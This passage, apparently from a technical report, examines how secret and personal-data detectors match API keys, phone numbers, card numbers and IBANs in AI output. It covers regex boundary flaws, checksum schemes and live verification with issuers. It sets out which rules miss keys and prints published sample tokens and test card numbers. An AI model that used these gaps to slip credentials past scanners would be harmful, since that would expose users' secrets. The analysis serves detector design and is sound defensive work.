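The rule leaves both lengths open, so another change of length would not break it. GitLab's *Rule Development Process* instead advises giving every part a fixed or bounded length. Both choices make sense. An open length adds few false positives when the key contains a rare marker, but if a key has only a short prefix, the rule relies heavily on length to distinguish it from other strings. A scanner should also keep its rule for the old format as long as old keys may still work.

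A rule with the wrong length can detect a key and still leave part of it exposed. GitLab's guide gives an example rule for Stripe, a payment company, that requires 99 letters or digits after "sk_live_". The rule in *gitleaks.toml*, the rules file shipped with GitLab 17.6.5, accepts 10 to 32 and has no closing boundary, so it matches only the first 32 characters of a 99-character key. That is enough to raise an alarm, but a detector that masked only the matched text would leave 67 characters of the key visible. The looser rule also flags Stripe's publishable keys, which developers are supposed to put in web pages.

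Before GitLab accepts a rule, the rule's author searches public code for matches, checks them for false positives, and collects up to five real examples. The rule must then reach 70% precision in testing. That threshold seems sensible for a tool that blocks a developer's upload, but a detector that silently masks strings could accept much lower precision, for the reasons given in the previous section.

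### Strings without a format of their own

Some issuers' keys have the same format as other kinds of string. A key for the monitoring service Datadog is 32 hexadecimal characters, and so is an MD5 hash, a common file fingerprint. A rule for such a key also has to check the surrounding text. To write GitLab's Datadog rule, a person enters the words "datadog" or "dd", "api" and "key", and a program generates the usual spellings, such as `datadog_api_key` and `DdApiKey`. The finished rule requires one of these names, then an equals sign or colon, then the 32 characters, with at most eight other characters on either side of the sign.

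This removes most hashes, but GitLab warns that it also misses keys in comments and function calls. It could miss even more keys in a chatbot's answers, because a phrase like "Your Datadog key is" followed by a real key contains neither a variable name nor an equals sign.

Many rules depend on context in this way. In *SecretSifter* (2026), a scanner for web traffic, 52 of the 186 rules (about 28%) require the vendor's name or a similar keyword nearby as well as the right format. The other 134 rely on the format alone. In the scanner that Mishra tested most closely, 12 of the 43 rules (also about 28%) need a keyword.

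### A prefix does not prove who issued the key

Services choose their own prefixes, and some have chosen the same one. *Secrets Story* (2025), by Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, lists several collisions. Stripe and Apideck both use "sk_live_", followed by similar formats. DeepSeek's keys start with "sk-", like OpenAI's older ones, and Notion and ConvertAPI share "secret_". Anthropic's keys start with "sk-ant-", so a loose rule for OpenAI keys would also match them. LaunchDarkly's keys consist of "api-" followed by a UUID, a pattern that also occurs by accident in web addresses, such as Semgrep's example, which contains "css-paint-api-" and a UUID.

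A rule that specifies exact lengths can tell DeepSeek's keys, which have 32 hexadecimal characters after the prefix, from OpenAI's older ones, which have 48 letters and digits. Where the formats are too similar, scanners look for the company's name nearby. But developers often use OpenAI's software library to reach DeepSeek, with code like `OpenAI(api_key=…, base_url="https://api.deepseek.com")`, and a rule that requires "deepseek" before the key misses it. Some developers also store a DeepSeek key in a variable called `openai_api_key`.

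If a detector only masks secrets, naming the wrong issuer hardly matters. The mistake is more serious when the detector checks the key with the issuer, because it sends a working secret to the wrong company. That company rejects the key, and the detector may then mark it as inactive. It would be better to record every issuer whose format the key matches.

### Where the string starts and ends

Boundaries stop a rule from matching part of a longer string, such as an encoded image. GitLab added them to the rules for its own tokens to reduce false positives. But they also make a rule miss secrets that touch other text. Semgrep searched GitHub for keys with a letter or digit directly beside them and found hundreds of valid ones that other scanners had missed, although the scanners differed in which kinds they caught. One person had pasted a token into the middle of a word in a code comment. In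 other cases the key followed a terminal colour code that ends in the letter "m", or a line break written out as `\n`. AI agents that copy terminal output into their transcripts are likely to produce strings like these.

The rarer a rule's prefix, the less the rule needs an opening boundary, which is useful for "sk-" but nearly useless for "ghp_". In random text made of the 64 characters of web-safe Base64, "ghp_" followed by 36 letters or digits appears about once in 53 million characters, while "sk-" followed by 48 letters or digits appears about once in 1.2 million. Words such as "task-" make accidental matches for "sk-" more common still.

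A closing boundary can also make a rule miss keys. Mishra measured this problem with boundary-mutation testing, in which a program generates strings from the rule's regular expression and puts them where keys appear in real code: in quotation marks, a configuration file, a list, a function call, or a web address. The program then records whether that particular rule fires. In the first trial, Mishra named the variable `SECRET`, and every key appeared to be detected because the scanner's generic rules matched the name. The misses became visible only after Mishra changed the name to the neutral `cfg_value`.

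Mishra applied the method to 24 of the scanner's 43 rules, using 120 strings per rule in each setting and leaving out rules that need a keyword or describe a larger structure. In ten settings that varied the surrounding text, the right rule fired at least 99.76% of the time. Two further settings fixed the key's last character. An underscore did not reduce detection, but a hyphen cut it to 52.33%. The scanner's entropy rule caught another 23.2% of the keys ending in a hyphen but labelled them less severe, and 24.5% raised no alarm. Only five of the 24 rules allow a final hyphen, and detection fell for all five.

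The cause is the closing `\b`. It requires a letter, digit or underscore on one side and something else on the other. If a key ends in a hyphen and a quotation mark follows, neither character is a letter, digit or underscore, so there is no boundary and the match fails. What happens next depends on how the rule specifies the length:

| Rule | Length of the last part | Keys with a final hyphen that the rule caught |
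|---|---|---|
| SendGrid | Exactly 43 | 0% |
| Google Cloud | Exactly 35 | 0% |
| OpenAI (newer keys) | 50 or more | 84.2% |
| JSON Web Token | 10 or more | 88.3% |
| Google OAuth | 68 or more | 89.2% |

The matching program can drop the hyphen and match a slightly shorter string only when the length is open. It then reports an incomplete key. The alarm is correct, but the issuer will reject the shortened key if the scanner sends it to them.

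About one SendGrid key in 64 ends in a hyphen, assuming all 64 characters are equally likely there. If a company had 640 such keys, this rule would miss about ten of them. The risk for JSON Web Tokens, which many websites use to keep people logged in, depends on the signature. The common HS256 type has a 32-byte signature, which leaves only four bits for the last character, so only 16 characters can appear there, and the hyphen is not one of them. For the longer HS384 type, the rule misses about one token in 548.

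Others have found the same mistake. Semgrep reports that some scanners missed NVIDIA keys ending in a hyphen. Cohen, in *Fix broken regular expressions causing false negatives*, repaired several GitLab rules and eliminated a test that had been failing 20% to 27% of the time. The test probably failed because it sometimes drew a string ending in a hyphen. In the GitLab 17.6.5 rules file, eight rules for GitLab's own tokens allow a hyphen and end in `\b`.

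Gitleaks avoids this problem, but many of its rules require the key to be followed by a quotation mark, a space, a backtick, a semicolon or the end of the line. They don't accept a comma, closing bracket or ampersand. When Mishra passed keys directly to a function, as in `f(key)`, version 8.21.2 missed every key of six of the nine types it otherwise detects, including keys for Amazon's cloud service and Stripe. It would also miss a key in the middle of a web address, where an ampersand usually follows. GitLab has copied the same list of characters into its rule for Google Cloud keys.

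### Repairing a boundary

Mishra's first repair replaced the closing `\b` with a check that the next character is not a hyphen, letter, digit or underscore. All five rules then caught every key that ended in a hyphen. But the SendGrid and Google Cloud rules now missed any key that ended in a letter or digit and was followed by a hyphen. The original rules had caught these keys. The second repair, `(?![A-Za-z0-9_])`, forbids only a letter, digit or underscore after the key. It passed both tests, and neither repair added a false positive on the real code Mishra scanned.

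That solution is a lookahead, a condition on text outside the match, and GitLab does not allow lookaheads because its matching engine, Hyperscan, doesn't support them. GitHub also uses Hyperscan for custom patterns but provides separate fields for the text before and after the secret. A rule for such an engine can include the following character in the match and mark the key itself with brackets:

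```
(SG\.[A-Za-z0-9_-]{22}\.[A-Za-z0-9_-]{43})(?:[^A-Za-z0-9_]|$)
```

This should accept the same keys as the second repair, but it needs testing because the first repair also looked right. Mishra's full set of tests takes less than 20 seconds.

### A ranking that changed with the test material

Mishra also compared false positives on 700 harmless lines, 200 of them made to look like credentials, and on 292,527 lines from four open-source projects. One of those projects was the scanner itself, which Mishra wrote.

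| Scanner | False positives on the 700 lines | Findings in four projects | Findings without Mishra's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra's scanner | 17 | 10 | 10 |
| Gitleaks | 0 | 61 | 12 |
| TruffleHog | 0 | 68 | 27 |

Mishra's scanner ranked last on the constructed test and first on real code. The constructed lines contained many random-looking strings, which triggered its entropy rule. Real projects have more documentation, and six of the scanner's ten false positives there were copies of one database address template, with "username" and "password" in place of real values.

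Much of the reversal comes from Mishra's own project, which is full of sample credentials that the scanner has special rules to ignore. Without that project, the two tools report nearly the same number of findings, ten for the scanner and twelve for TruffleHog. TruffleHog ran with live verification switched off, so it couldn't discard keys that no longer work.

The study doesn't establish which scanner finds the most secrets either. It used 400 generated keys of ten types, and each scanner caught either all the keys of a type or none, so there are effectively only ten observations. The largest gap, four types, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.125). The results also depended on how realistic the fake keys were. Gitleaks found 80% of the keys when the JSON Web Tokens were random characters and 90% when they had a proper internal structure, because its rule checks that structure and correctly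 rejected the random ones. The boundary defects are much better established, since anyone can confirm them by reading the rules.

### Phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses

Personal identifiers have no issuer's prefix, so their rules depend on numbering plans and context. Subramani and colleagues call their detectors R&R, for "regexes and rules". Their phone detector matches ten digits in the North American pattern that are not followed by another digit, then checks that the area code exists and that the next three digits are a valid exchange code. It rejects familiar placeholders such as 1234567890, numbers surrounded mostly by other numbers, and any number with a word like "isbn", "patent" or "tracking" in the 20 characters before it.

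The team checked 1,750 detections from the Pile by hand to compare R&R with an earlier set of detectors, WIMBD. Precision for phone numbers rose from nearly 0 to an average of 0.3. The paper does not separate the effect of the numbering plan from that of the context words. The plan alone can't rule out many false positives. It bars area codes and exchange codes from beginning with 0 or 1, but 64% of random ten-digit strings meet that condition, and the list of area codes in use narrows this only somewhat.

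The starting point of "nearly 0" is doubtful. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the WIMBD detectors, reports 65% precision in a check of 100 phone matches from the Pile. At that precision, the detector's 58.5 million matches would include about 38 million real phone numbers, whereas R&R's results imply about 278,000. If the higher figure is right, R&R discards more than 99% of the real numbers. The two teams' estimates for email and IP addresses are much closer, so a difference between their copies of the Pile is unlikely to explain the gap. They also drew their samples differently, but that hardly seems enough to account for it. Neither team measured recall, so we don't know how many real numbers R&R's stricter rules lose.

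Some losses are easy to predict. R&R would reject a real phone number that follows "in case of fire call", because "case" is one of the context words. Elazar and colleagues found that the same phone rule had a precision of 92% on ordinary web pages and 9% on computer code, so a company that runs both a chatbot and a coding assistant should measure precision separately for each.

For email addresses, R&R requires a name, an @ sign, and a domain that contains a period but doesn't start or end with one. The software version `ui@0.7.3`, part of a false match that Elazar and colleagues list, meets these conditions. Requiring that the domain not end in a number would remove it. IP addresses are harder to check because the most common kind consists of four numbers from 0 to 255, and so do many version numbers. WIMBD's false matches include "version number 10.0.0.163" and section 8.6.2.2 of a technical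 standard. R&R was not significantly better than WIMBD on IP addresses, and only about 57% of its matches were real. Its context words include "edition" and "volume" but not "version" or "section", which would be worth adding.

Checking context words doesn't rule out `MAXINT = 2147483647` as a phone number, and neither does checking the numbering plan, because 214 is a Dallas area code and 748 is a valid exchange code. The published rules of Subramani and colleagues exclude it only because it is on their list of placeholders, which can't cover every number a program might print. For example, one of WIMBD's false matches in the Pile was `b = 2083899728`, which starts with Idaho's area code, 208.

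## Applying checksums to secrets and identifiers

A detector can't tell from the digits alone whether 2083899728 is a phone number or a value that a program printed. A card number is easier to check because its last digit depends on all the others. IBANs and GitHub's older tokens also contain characters that the issuer calculated from the rest. A detector can repeat that calculation offline and drop candidates that don't match.

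### Three checksums by hand

The Luhn test for card numbers doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these results to the remaining digits, and the number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. In the Mastercard test number 5555 5555 5555 4444, the test doubles six 5s and two 4s. Each 5 becomes 10 and then 1, and each 4 becomes 8, so these digits add up to 6 + 16 = 22. The other six 5s and two 4s add 38, bringing the total to 60, so the number passes.

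The IBAN test, MOD 97, uses division instead. For the German example DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00, it takes three steps:

1. Move the first four characters to the end, which gives 370400440532013000DE89.
2. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. D becomes 13 and E becomes 14, so the result is 370400440532013000131489.
3. Divide by 97. The IBAN passes if the remainder is 1.

A pocket calculator can't hold 24 digits, but it can do the division in pieces if each remainder goes in front of the next few digits:

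```
370400440  ÷ 97 leaves 23
235320130  ÷ 97 leaves 70
700013148  ÷ 97 leaves 38
389        ÷ 97 leaves 1
```

GitHub's checksum is a CRC-32, a type of checksum that engineers designed to catch transmission errors. It treats the bits of the text as one long binary number, divides that by a fixed 33-bit divisor (with a simplified subtraction that never carries), and keeps the 32-bit remainder. Nobody would do this by hand for 30 characters, but the last step is easy to follow. *base62-token.js* (ONeal, 2022), a small program library that imitates GitHub's format, gives this example:

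```
ghp_  zQWBuTSOoRi4A9spHcVY5ncnsDkxkJ  0mLq17
```

The CRC-32 of the 30 characters in the middle is 714,468,973. GitHub writes this number in Base62, whose digits are 0–9, A–Z and a–z, in that order, for the values 0 to 61:

714,468,973 = 0 × 62⁵ + 48 × 62⁴ + 21 × 62³ + 52 × 62² + 1 × 62 + 7

The digit for 48 is m, for 21 is L, and for 52 is q. The result, 0mLq17, matches the end of the token.

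### How many random strings pass

About 1 in 10 random digit strings passes the Luhn test, because the last digit is added without doubling and exactly one of its ten possible values makes the total a multiple of 10. About 1 in 97 random strings passes MOD 97, because only one of the 97 possible remainders is valid and all are about equally common. In a GitHub token, only one of the 62⁶ possible suffixes matches the 30 characters before it, so a random suffix passes about once in 57 billion tries.

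A detector can rely more on some checksums than on others. According to Microsoft's *GitHub personal access token*, Microsoft's service can make a positive detection from the string alone if that type of string has a checksum. This is reasonable for a CRC-32, but a single Luhn digit is much weaker evidence, so a detector that relies on one should also check the prefix, the length and the surrounding words.

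The table compares the common schemes. The last column matters when people copy numbers by hand, and also shows which damaged numbers a detector can still recognise.

| Checksum | Used for | Calculation | Random strings that pass | Typing errors that can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luhn | Card numbers, IMEI numbers of mobile phones | Double every second digit; total must be a multiple of 10 | 1 in 10 | 09 typed as 90, and a few double errors such as 22 for 55 |
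| ISBN-10 | Older books | Multiply the digits by 10, 9, 8 and so on; total must be a multiple of 11 (a final X counts as 10) | 1 in 11 | No single wrong digit or swap of neighbours |
| ISBN-13 | Newer books; retail barcodes use the same rule | Multiply alternately by 1 and 3; total must be a multiple of 10 | 1 in 10 | Swaps of neighbours that differ by 5 |
| MOD 11-2 | ORCID numbers | Add each digit to a running total and double it; the last character must bring the remainder to 1 after division by 11 | 1 in 11 | No single wrong digit or swap of neighbours |
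| Verhoeff | Aadhaar, India's national identity number | Combine the digits through two lookup tables | 1 in 10 | No single wrong digit or swap of neighbours |
| Routing number | US banks | Multiply by 3, 7, 1, 3, 7, 1 and so on; total must be a multiple of 10 | 1 in 10 | Swaps of neighbours that differ by 5 |
| MOD 97 | IBANs | As above | 1 in 97 | No single wrong digit or swap of neighbouring digits |
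| CRC-32 | Older GitHub tokens | As above | 1 in 57 billion | No change within four neighbouring characters |

A format rule can make up for a weak checksum. US routing numbers begin with 00 to 12, 21 to 32, 61 to 72, or 80, which covers 38 of the 100 possible two-digit pairs. About 1 in 26 random nine-digit strings passes both this rule and the checksum. Social Security numbers, phone numbers, email addresses, IP addresses, dates of birth, UUIDs and keys that consist only of random characters are among the types with no check character.

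### GitHub's redesign in 2021

On 31 March 2021, GitHub replaced the hash-like format of its tokens with a new one. According to GitHub's *Authentication token format updates are generally available* (2021), the change covered personal access tokens, two kinds of app token, OAuth tokens and refresh tokens. GitHub urged users to replace their old tokens so that its scanner could recognise them.

The new tokens are still 40 characters long. They start with a prefix such as "ghp_" for personal access tokens or "ghs_" for a GitHub App's own tokens. GitHub chose the underscore because standard Base64 does not use it, so a random encoded string can't contain the prefix by accident. Double-clicking also selects the whole token, which would not happen with a hyphen. Six characters are used for the checksum, but the tokens still contain more randomness than before because they use a larger alphabet.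 Thirty random letters and digits contain about 178 bits of randomness, compared with 160 bits for 40 hexadecimal characters.

GitHub's figure of 0.5% false positives with the prefix alone was a forecast made at launch, not a measurement. GitHub also predicted, without measuring, that the checksum would remove almost all the rest. The announcement doesn't define the rate, which could be a share of alerts or of harmless strings.

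Random text almost never contains "ghp_" followed by 36 letters and digits, so most false positives that remain after checking the prefix must be strings that somebody wrote to look like tokens, such as placeholders in documentation. The checksum removes these because a person who types 36 arbitrary characters won't produce the right suffix. It can't remove a revoked token or a published example such as ONeal's.

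A valid checksum is especially informative in AI output because a model that invents a token for sample code has almost no chance of guessing the right suffix. If the suffix is right, the model almost certainly copied the token from a file, the user's message or its training data, unless it ran a program to compute the suffix.

Later in 2021, GitHub replaced the plain UUID tokens of the package registry npm with tokens of the same design. Other companies have adopted similar formats. The hosting company Vercel introduced five token types with CRC-32 checksums in February 2026, according to MongoDB's *Changelog* for its scanner Kingfisher. In April, Cloudflare's *API tokens now detectable by secret scanning tools* (2026) announced prefixed tokens. Cloudflare's *Token formats* explains that they consist of a prefix such as "cfut_", 40 characters and a checksum. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner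 program* recommends a unique prefix, a highly random string and a 32-bit checksum to any company that wants GitHub to look for its tokens.

It is less clear whether the checksum helps those companies. ASF Tooling's *Draft ASF token standard FAQ*, on a proposed token format for the Apache Software Foundation, finds no evidence that GitHub verifies the checksums in other organisations' tokens. It also mentions an argument that a 16-bit checksum would be enough. Such a checksum lets through 1 in 65,536 random strings, which is few enough when a distinctive prefix has already ruled out nearly everything else.

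Neither length protects against deliberate fakes, because CRC-32 uses no secret and ONeal's library can generate passing tokens in one line of code. A matching CRC is good evidence against accidental matches, but it isn't cryptographic proof. A comment in the *keyhog-scanner 0.5.40* code is therefore wrong to call it "cryptographic proof" that a token is well formed. Someone could flood a review queue with millions of convincing tokens, and only GitHub could tell that it had never issued them.

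### A tighter pattern for the same tokens

ASF Tooling also noticed a flaw in GitHub's design that is useful to scanners. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, but six Base62 characters have 57 billion combinations, so about 12 in 13 suffixes can never occur. ASF Tooling calls this "sloppy design" because a regular expression for the token accepts strings with these impossible suffixes.

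The impossible suffixes are easy to recognise. The largest 32-bit number is smaller than 5 × 62⁵, so the first character of the suffix is always 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. A scanner that supports only regular expressions can therefore use part of the checksum:

```
\bghp_[A-Za-z0-9]{30}[0-4][A-Za-z0-9]{5}\b
```

This rule rejects 57 in 62 random strings (92%) that have the right prefix and length, without rejecting any token in the 2021 format. It also rejects "ghp_" followed by a row of x's. The full checksum calculation is far stricter, but the pattern needs no extra computation and also works in Hyperscan.

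### Newer GitHub tokens

The checksum is certain to apply only to the token types that GitHub described in 2021. In 2022, GitHub added fine-grained personal access tokens, which begin with "github_pat_". ASF Tooling says that their format is undocumented and, because GitHub did not mention CRC-32, suspects that they no longer use it. They might instead contain a CRC-32 calculated with a secret text, which outsiders could not check.

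Some scanners guess how a token's checksum is calculated. For GitHub's fine-grained tokens, *keyhog-scanner 0.5.39* expects a prefix followed by 22 letters or digits, an underscore, and 59 more letters or digits. It tests whether the last six characters are the CRC-32 of the characters before them, starting either after the prefix or after that underscore. If neither matches, it marks the token invalid. Version 0.5.40 discards every match that its checksum code marks invalid. If both guesses are wrong, a scanner built this way will discard nearly every genuine fine-grained token.

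The installation tokens of 2026 create the same problem. They keep the old "ghs_" prefix, followed by the app's ID, an underscore and a JSON Web Token, but GitHub's notices don't mention a CRC-32 suffix. The open-source scanner CredSweeper has a filter that computes the CRC-32 for any candidate beginning with "gh", one more character and an underscore, and discards the candidate if its last six characters don't match. Judging by this code, the filter would discard the new tokens even if CredSweeper's pattern found them.

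Both formats remain in use, because GitHub's change does not affect Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own machines. In May, GitHub (2026) explained how to tell them apart: the new token contains two dots and the old one contains none. It also recommended a pattern for apps that need to accept both, which it had to correct eleven days after publication:

```
ghs_[A-Za-z0-9\.\-_]{36,}
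```

This pattern suits an app that receives nothing but a token. In a chatbot's answer, however, it also matches the full stop at the end of a sentence. An older token then appears to have 41 characters and fails its checksum. Two separate rules would avoid this:

```
\bghs_[A-Za-z0-9]{30}[0-4][A-Za-z0-9]{5}\b
\bghs_[0-9]+_eyJ[A-Za-z0-9_-]+\.eyJ[A-Za-z0-9_-]+\.[A-Za-z0-9_-]+
```

The scanner would compute the CRC-32 only for matches of the first rule. The second rule relies on the structure of JSON Web Tokens, whose first two parts normally begin with "eyJ", the encoded form of an opening brace and quotation mark. GitHub has not promised to keep this structure, so anyone using the rule should test it regularly on a fresh token. More changes are likely, since GitHub has also announced plans for new user-to-server tokens in parts of its Copilot service.

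A checksum function therefore needs three possible results: valid, invalid and not applicable. Keyhog has all three, and it correctly returns "not applicable" for the 2021 personal access tokens when the length is wrong. MongoDB's *Writing Custom Rules for Kingfisher* describes an option, `skip_if_missing`, that lets tokens predating the checksum through when the rule finds no checksum part. If a checksum is present but wrong, Kingfisher drops the finding and records this only in its debug log, where few people will look.

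### Mistakes in the checksum code

An error in the checksum code is more dangerous than a loose pattern because it makes the detector discard real secrets without an alert, while the false alarms from a loose pattern are visible.

Base62 often causes confusion because programmers use at least three different orders for its 62 characters. Review Board's *Add checksum checking when validating VendorChecksum API tokens* (2022) corrected a token generator that had swapped the capital and lowercase letters, but the software had to keep accepting tokens already issued with the wrong order. GitHub's announcement did not specify which order it uses. In *Noodling with the GitHub PAT checksum*, jennybc (2024) compared the calculation with a real token and concluded that the capitals "seem" to come first.

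If a scanner makes this mistake, a genuine GitHub token passes only when its suffix contains no letters. The first character of the suffix is always a digit, and each of the other five has a 10 in 62 chance of being one, so only about 1 in 9,000 genuine tokens would pass.

MongoDB had to correct its checksum rules for npm, GitHub, Confluent and GitLab tokens in version 1.81.0 of Kingfisher. Keeping at least one revoked but genuine token of every type, and checking that the scanner still finds it after each change, would catch many such errors. ONeal's example can serve as the test token for the 2021 GitHub format.

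### The Drupal test

The Drupal trial of March 2026 shows how Luhn and MOD 97 perform on the kind of strings chatbots write. The card pattern in Drupal's AI guardrails accepts 13 to 20 digits in a row, with optional spaces or hyphens. ajv009 compared the pattern's matches with and without Luhn.

ajv009 reports that Luhn reduced the false positives from 21 to 7. The published table lists only 20 harmless numbers, so the correct reduction is from 20 to 7, or 65%. The seven survivors really do pass the Luhn test.

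ajv009 calls these passes coincidental and says they fit the expected rate of about 10%. They don't fit it well. If each number had a 1 in 10 chance, seven or more of 20 would pass only about once in 400 such tests. One survivor is an IMEI number, and real IMEI numbers always pass because their last digit is a Luhn digit. (The table's other IMEI number fails, so it can't be genuine.) Without those two, 6 of 18 still pass, which should happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Book numbers and barcodes don't explain the excess, because their different checksum leaves them with roughly a 1 in 10 chance of passing Luhn. The likeliest explanation is the choice of examples, since someone who wants to show the limits of a test has a reason to include numbers that pass it.

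ajv009 suggests adding the card networks' prefixes and lengths. The table shows what this would do to the seven survivors, using the current ranges of the six networks in the test: Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover, JCB and Diners Club.

| Number | What it is | Would prefix and length rules remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| 9780062316110 | Book number | Yes |
| 9780735211292 | Book number | Yes |
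| 5901234123457 | Product barcode | Yes |
| 20260322150000 | Timestamp | Yes |
| 490154203237518 | IMEI number | Yes, since a Visa number starting with 4 has 16 digits, not 15 |
| 9876543210987 | Database ID | Yes |
| 2718281828459045 | Digits of the constant *e* | No |

The last number passes because it falls in Mastercard's newer range, 2221 to 2720. ajv009's short version of the rule includes only the older range, 51 to 55. Using it would remove the digits of *e*, but also 2223003122003222, one of the ten cards the detector should find.

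On this list, the prefix and length rules alone remove 19 of the 20 harmless numbers, and adding Luhn does not remove the last one. Luhn would help in traffic with many sixteen-digit database keys. About 22% of random sixteen-digit strings begin with an allowed prefix, mostly because Visa uses everything that starts with 4 and Mastercard uses another tenth of the range. Adding Luhn would reduce the share that pass to 2.2%.

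MOD 97 rejected all 12 IBAN lookalikes, which is consistent with the theoretical pass rate of 1 in 97 but is weak evidence for it. At that rate, a sample of 12 has an 88% chance of containing no passes, but even a true pass rate of 22% would give this result one time in twenty. A format rule would also have been enough, since none of the 12 strings has both a country code from the official IBAN registry and the correct length for that country.

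### When the pattern captures too much

A checksum gives the right answer only if the detector applies it to the right characters. ajv009 found that Drupal's IBAN pattern allows a space before every character and ignores capitalisation, so a match can continue into the words after the IBAN. In "IBAN DE89370400440532013000 is valid", the pattern matches everything from "DE89" to "valid".

ajv009 proposed fixing this separately, but it matters a great deal once MOD 97 comes into use. With the letters of "is valid" included, the remainder is 35 instead of 1. The guardrail would then reject the match and let a genuine IBAN through, even though the old pattern-only version would have blocked it. The test didn't reveal this because it checked each IBAN on its own. A better method is to read the country code, take as many characters as that country's IBANs have (22 for Germany), and only then compute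 the checksum.

Card numbers have the same problem when an expiry date follows. In "4111 1111 1111 1111 12/27", Drupal's card pattern captures 18 digits, up to the slash. Their Luhn total is 34, so the check fails and the card number gets through.

Testing every sixteen-digit stretch within a longer match gives the detector more chances to accept a number by accident. A 20-digit tracking number contains five such stretches, and the chance that at least one passes Luhn is about 41%. It would be better to test only stretches that start where a group of digits begins and that have an allowed prefix.

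### Real numbers that fail

Luhn catches every single-digit error, which is ideal for an online shop but makes a leak detector miss every real card number with one mistyped digit. Such a number is still sensitive because the original is easy to recover. For each of the 16 positions, exactly one replacement digit makes the total valid, so anyone who suspects a typing error has only 16 numbers to try.

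If a text shows the first six and last four digits of a sixteen-digit card number, a million combinations could fill the gap, but only 100,000 of them pass the Luhn check. Masking a single digit offers even less protection, because only one value passes.

A strong checksum makes light masking of a token nearly useless. If someone hides five of the 30 random characters in a GitHub token, there are about 916 million ways to fill them in, and on average about 0.2 wrong ones would match the CRC-32 checksum. A computer can test them all offline. A detector that discards the masked token because its checksum fails would discard a secret that others can recover.

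A detector that only masks text can reasonably mask a number that fails the Luhn check if words like "card number" appear nearby, as Hsu and Berlin's does. A filter that blocks whole answers has more reason to require numbers to pass. Before deciding, teams also need to find out how their test data was made, because synthetic card numbers often ignore the checksum, which makes the check appear to miss more real cards than it does.

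### Invented numbers that pass

Test card numbers pass the checksum by design, and a coding assistant that explains how to set up payments will probably print some of them. Payment companies publish these numbers, so a detector can keep a list of them as exceptions. It can do the same for well-known example IBANs, such as the German one above.

Numbers that a model invents are harder to filter out. Sixteen arbitrary digits have a 1 in 10 chance of passing the Luhn check, even if the number belongs to nobody, and an invented IBAN has about a 1 in 97 chance of passing its own check. These are baselines, and the share that passes would be higher if a model reproduced test numbers from its training data or calculated correct check digits. The rate probably varies between models and prompts, but a team could easily measure it by asking its model for 400 invented card numbers, setting aside known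 test numbers, and counting how many of the rest pass. If the true rate is 10%, a sample of about 400 would usually give a result between 7% and 13%.

For references, a wrong checksum is grounds for suspicion. If a model makes up the last digit, the checksum catches it nine times out of ten for an ISBN-13 and ten times out of eleven for an ORCID number. But an author who mistypes the ISBN of a real book causes the same failure, so the checksum can't distinguish an invented book from a typing error.

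## Asking the issuer whether a credential works

A revoked GitHub token still has a correct checksum, so a detector can't determine offline whether a token grants access. Live verification checks with the issuer, but the result holds only for that moment, and the check requires sending the secret to another company.

### One request, three possible results

A verifier needs four steps:

1. Choose a request that requires a valid credential, changes nothing and returns as little as possible.
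2. Send it with the candidate to an address that the programmer has written into the verifier. If the address came from the scanned text, an attacker could have keys delivered to their own server.
3. Read the status code, the three-digit number at the start of a web server's reply, and discard the rest.
4. Record the date and one of three results: live, rejected or no answer.

| Reply | Usual meaning | Result to record |
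|---|---|---|
| 200 | The service accepted the credential | Live |
| 401 | The service did not accept it | Rejected |
| 403 | Differs between services | Needs a rule for each service |
| 429 | The verifier has sent too many requests | No answer; try again later |
| 500 or above, or silence | The service failed | No answer; try again later |

Some services don't follow this pattern. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, returns 403 for a key it doesn't recognise. GitHub returns 403 when a working installation token requests a user profile, because the token belongs to an app rather than a user. Slack returns 200 even for an invalid token, with the error in the response body, so a verifier that read only the status code would mark every Slack candidate as live. Whoever writes the rule for a service should test it with one working key and one revoked key.

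The choice of request also affects how much data the check exposes. According to GitHub's *About validity checks*, GitHub typically sends read-only requests and picks the least intrusive ones, which return no personal information. For AWS keys, scanners use GetCallerIdentity, which only identifies the account behind the key. TruffleHog tests Stripe keys by requesting the account's list of charges, so a working key returns customers' payments. Requesting the account balance instead would reveal less.

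Many credentials have parts that don't work alone, such as the ID and secret of an AWS key. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) describes web applications using Microsoft's Azure, where a client secret was useless without the application's ID and the address of the resource it opened. In 63 of the 113 applications that exposed live credentials, one file contained the complete set. When a part is missing, the verifier can't send a meaningful request and should record "no answer". In an agent's transcript, the ID and secret may be in different messages, so the verifier may have to try several combinations. Three IDs and four secrets make twelve pairs, most of which will fail even if every key is good.

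### Who else sees the key

Live verification can leak the secret being checked. Telegram's interface puts the token in the web address, and many companies log every address their servers contact. A verifier should keep these requests out of ordinary logs and record a hash of each key instead of the key itself.

The request may also go to the wrong company, because some issuers use the same key prefix. If the surrounding text doesn't show who issued a key, it is safest not to send it. False candidates can be sensitive too, since a session ID that looks like a GitHub token may give access to somebody's account on another site.

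Owners may not want the test either. To them, it looks like an attacker trying out a stolen key, and some companies plant decoy keys that raise an alarm when anyone uses them. GitHub makes the check optional for other companies' tokens. According to GitHub's *Introducing secret scanning validity checks for major cloud services*, an administrator has to switch on a setting that mentions "sending it to the relevant partner". A chatbot user who pastes a key into a conversation has not agreed to this. Gorijala's detector makes no outbound verification calls, which avoids these problems but leaves revoked keys in the results.

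### Two million candidates from ten million websites

*Keys on Doormats* contains the best available measurement of what live verification removes. The researchers used a September 2025 crawl of about 10 million popular websites, which saved everything each landing page loaded. They first ran TruffleHog offline and found strings that resembled 557 types of credential. Then they chose 14 services whose keys can be used to do serious damage, read TruffleHog's verification code for each to make sure it was harmless, and ran the scanner again with verification on.

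Of roughly 2 million candidates, 1,748 were live, or 0.09%. The last column of the table divides candidates by live keys.

| Service | Candidates | Live | Share live | Candidates per live key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 219 | 186 | 85% | 1.2 |
| Slack | 130 | 66 | 51% | 2 |
| Stripe | 654 | 277 | 42% | 2.4 |
| SendGrid | 255 | 100 | 39% | 2.6 |
| Twilio | 295 | 99 | 34% | 3 |
| Bitly | 207 | 57 | 28% | 3.6 |
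| Mailchimp | 492 | 124 | 25% | 4 |
| Azure | 377 | 73 | 19% | 5 |
| AWS | 1,515 | 283 | 19% | 5 |
| OpenAI | 1,037 | 181 | 17% | 6 |
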